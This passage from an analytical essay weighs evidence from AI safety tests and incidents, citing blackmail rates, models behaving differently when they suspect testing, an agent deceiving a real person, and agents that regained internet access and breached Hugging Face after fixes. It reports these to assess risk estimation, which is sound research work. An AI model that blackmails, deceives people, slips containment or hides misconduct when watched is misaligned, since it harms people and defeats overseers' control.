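Suppose, for illustration, that one deployment in a million met the test's conditions. A 96% blackmail rate in the test would then mean about one case of blackmail per million deployments. The test measured only the rate of blackmail under those conditions, not how often the conditions occur.

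Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), criticised research on AI scheming more generally, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers then relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a clear theory to test. These objections are fair to raise against claims about a model's goals, but they do less to weaken the narrower claim that a model will write a threat under stated conditions, which other researchers can check by repeating the test.

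A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This could mean tests understate the danger, but the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so something else about the runs could explain the gap. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by a large international group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

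AISI's 2026 incident is a partial answer to the critics, including Summerfield, who worked at the institute. Nobody had written a story to provoke deception, and the agent tried to deceive a real person. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called the incident the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. However, AISI had removed safeguards that ordinary users' models have. OpenAI found that giving its agents the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A rate measured without those protections may therefore be far too high for customers but about right for the developer's own laboratory.

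### Reassurance from an incomplete list

A list of hazards can also lead people to underestimate risk, because adding up the risks of the accidents analysts have thought of leaves out the ones they haven't. The Reactor Safety Study's executive summary gave a low total with too little warning about this omission. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, had earlier doubted that analysts could be sure they had considered enough failure modes.

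OpenAI's response to the first security incident shows how quickly an incomplete list can fail. On 5 and 6 July, its staff blocked the weaknesses they had found, removed exposed passwords and restricted what agents could ask of the shared software service. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to reach the internet and had rebuilt their message board. OpenAI's security team did not detect the new activity until 19 July. A safety case for resuming the tests would have needed evidence that the agents could not find other routes, or that somebody would notice promptly if they did.

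OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than success on a new incident would be, because OpenAI's researchers had used hindsight from this incident to improve the monitors they used to review it.

A test with many tasks can still leave out important conditions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, describes a simulation in which Astra received 34 serious misconduct flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models did the same number of tasks, the rate fell from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 1,600, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra searched for passwords and similar credentials more often than Sol. In separate simulations, AISI found that Astra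 attempted unsanctioned attacks through shared software more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Both results can be correct, because the simulations covered different conditions. A company that looked only at the 54,218 tasks would conclude that the newer model was safer, which would be wrong for the hazard AISI tested. A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

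### Evidence that beliefs changed

Much of the evidence that these incidents changed anyone's mind is what people have said about them. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the breach "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence, and OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. But Cotra already worked on AI risk, and a company can use such words without changing its estimate of the risk. OpenAI's pause is better evidence because it delayed the company's research and cost it money.

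No published survey appears to have asked the same experts or members of the public to estimate the risk before and after the summer's incidents. A poll taken only afterwards could show that people are worried, but not whether they were just as worried in June. Researchers would do better to question the same people twice and show the August reports to a randomly chosen half of them in between. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of the reports from the effect of other news.

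Such a survey should also ask how sure people are. Suppose two experts both expect unsanctioned actions in 1% of runs like AISI's. The first is as confident as if she had seen 1 failure in 100 runs, and the second as if he had seen 100 in 10,000. Both then read about the 10 failures in 122 runs and treat the runs as independent. A standard way to update is to add the new cases to the old:

first expert: (1 + 10) / (100 + 122) = 5.0%

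second expert: (100 + 10) / (10,000 + 122) = 1.1%

The same study raises one expert's estimate fivefold and barely changes the other's, though both have reasoned correctly. But if the second expert's confidence came from years of testing older models without internet access, he should have given those runs less weight.
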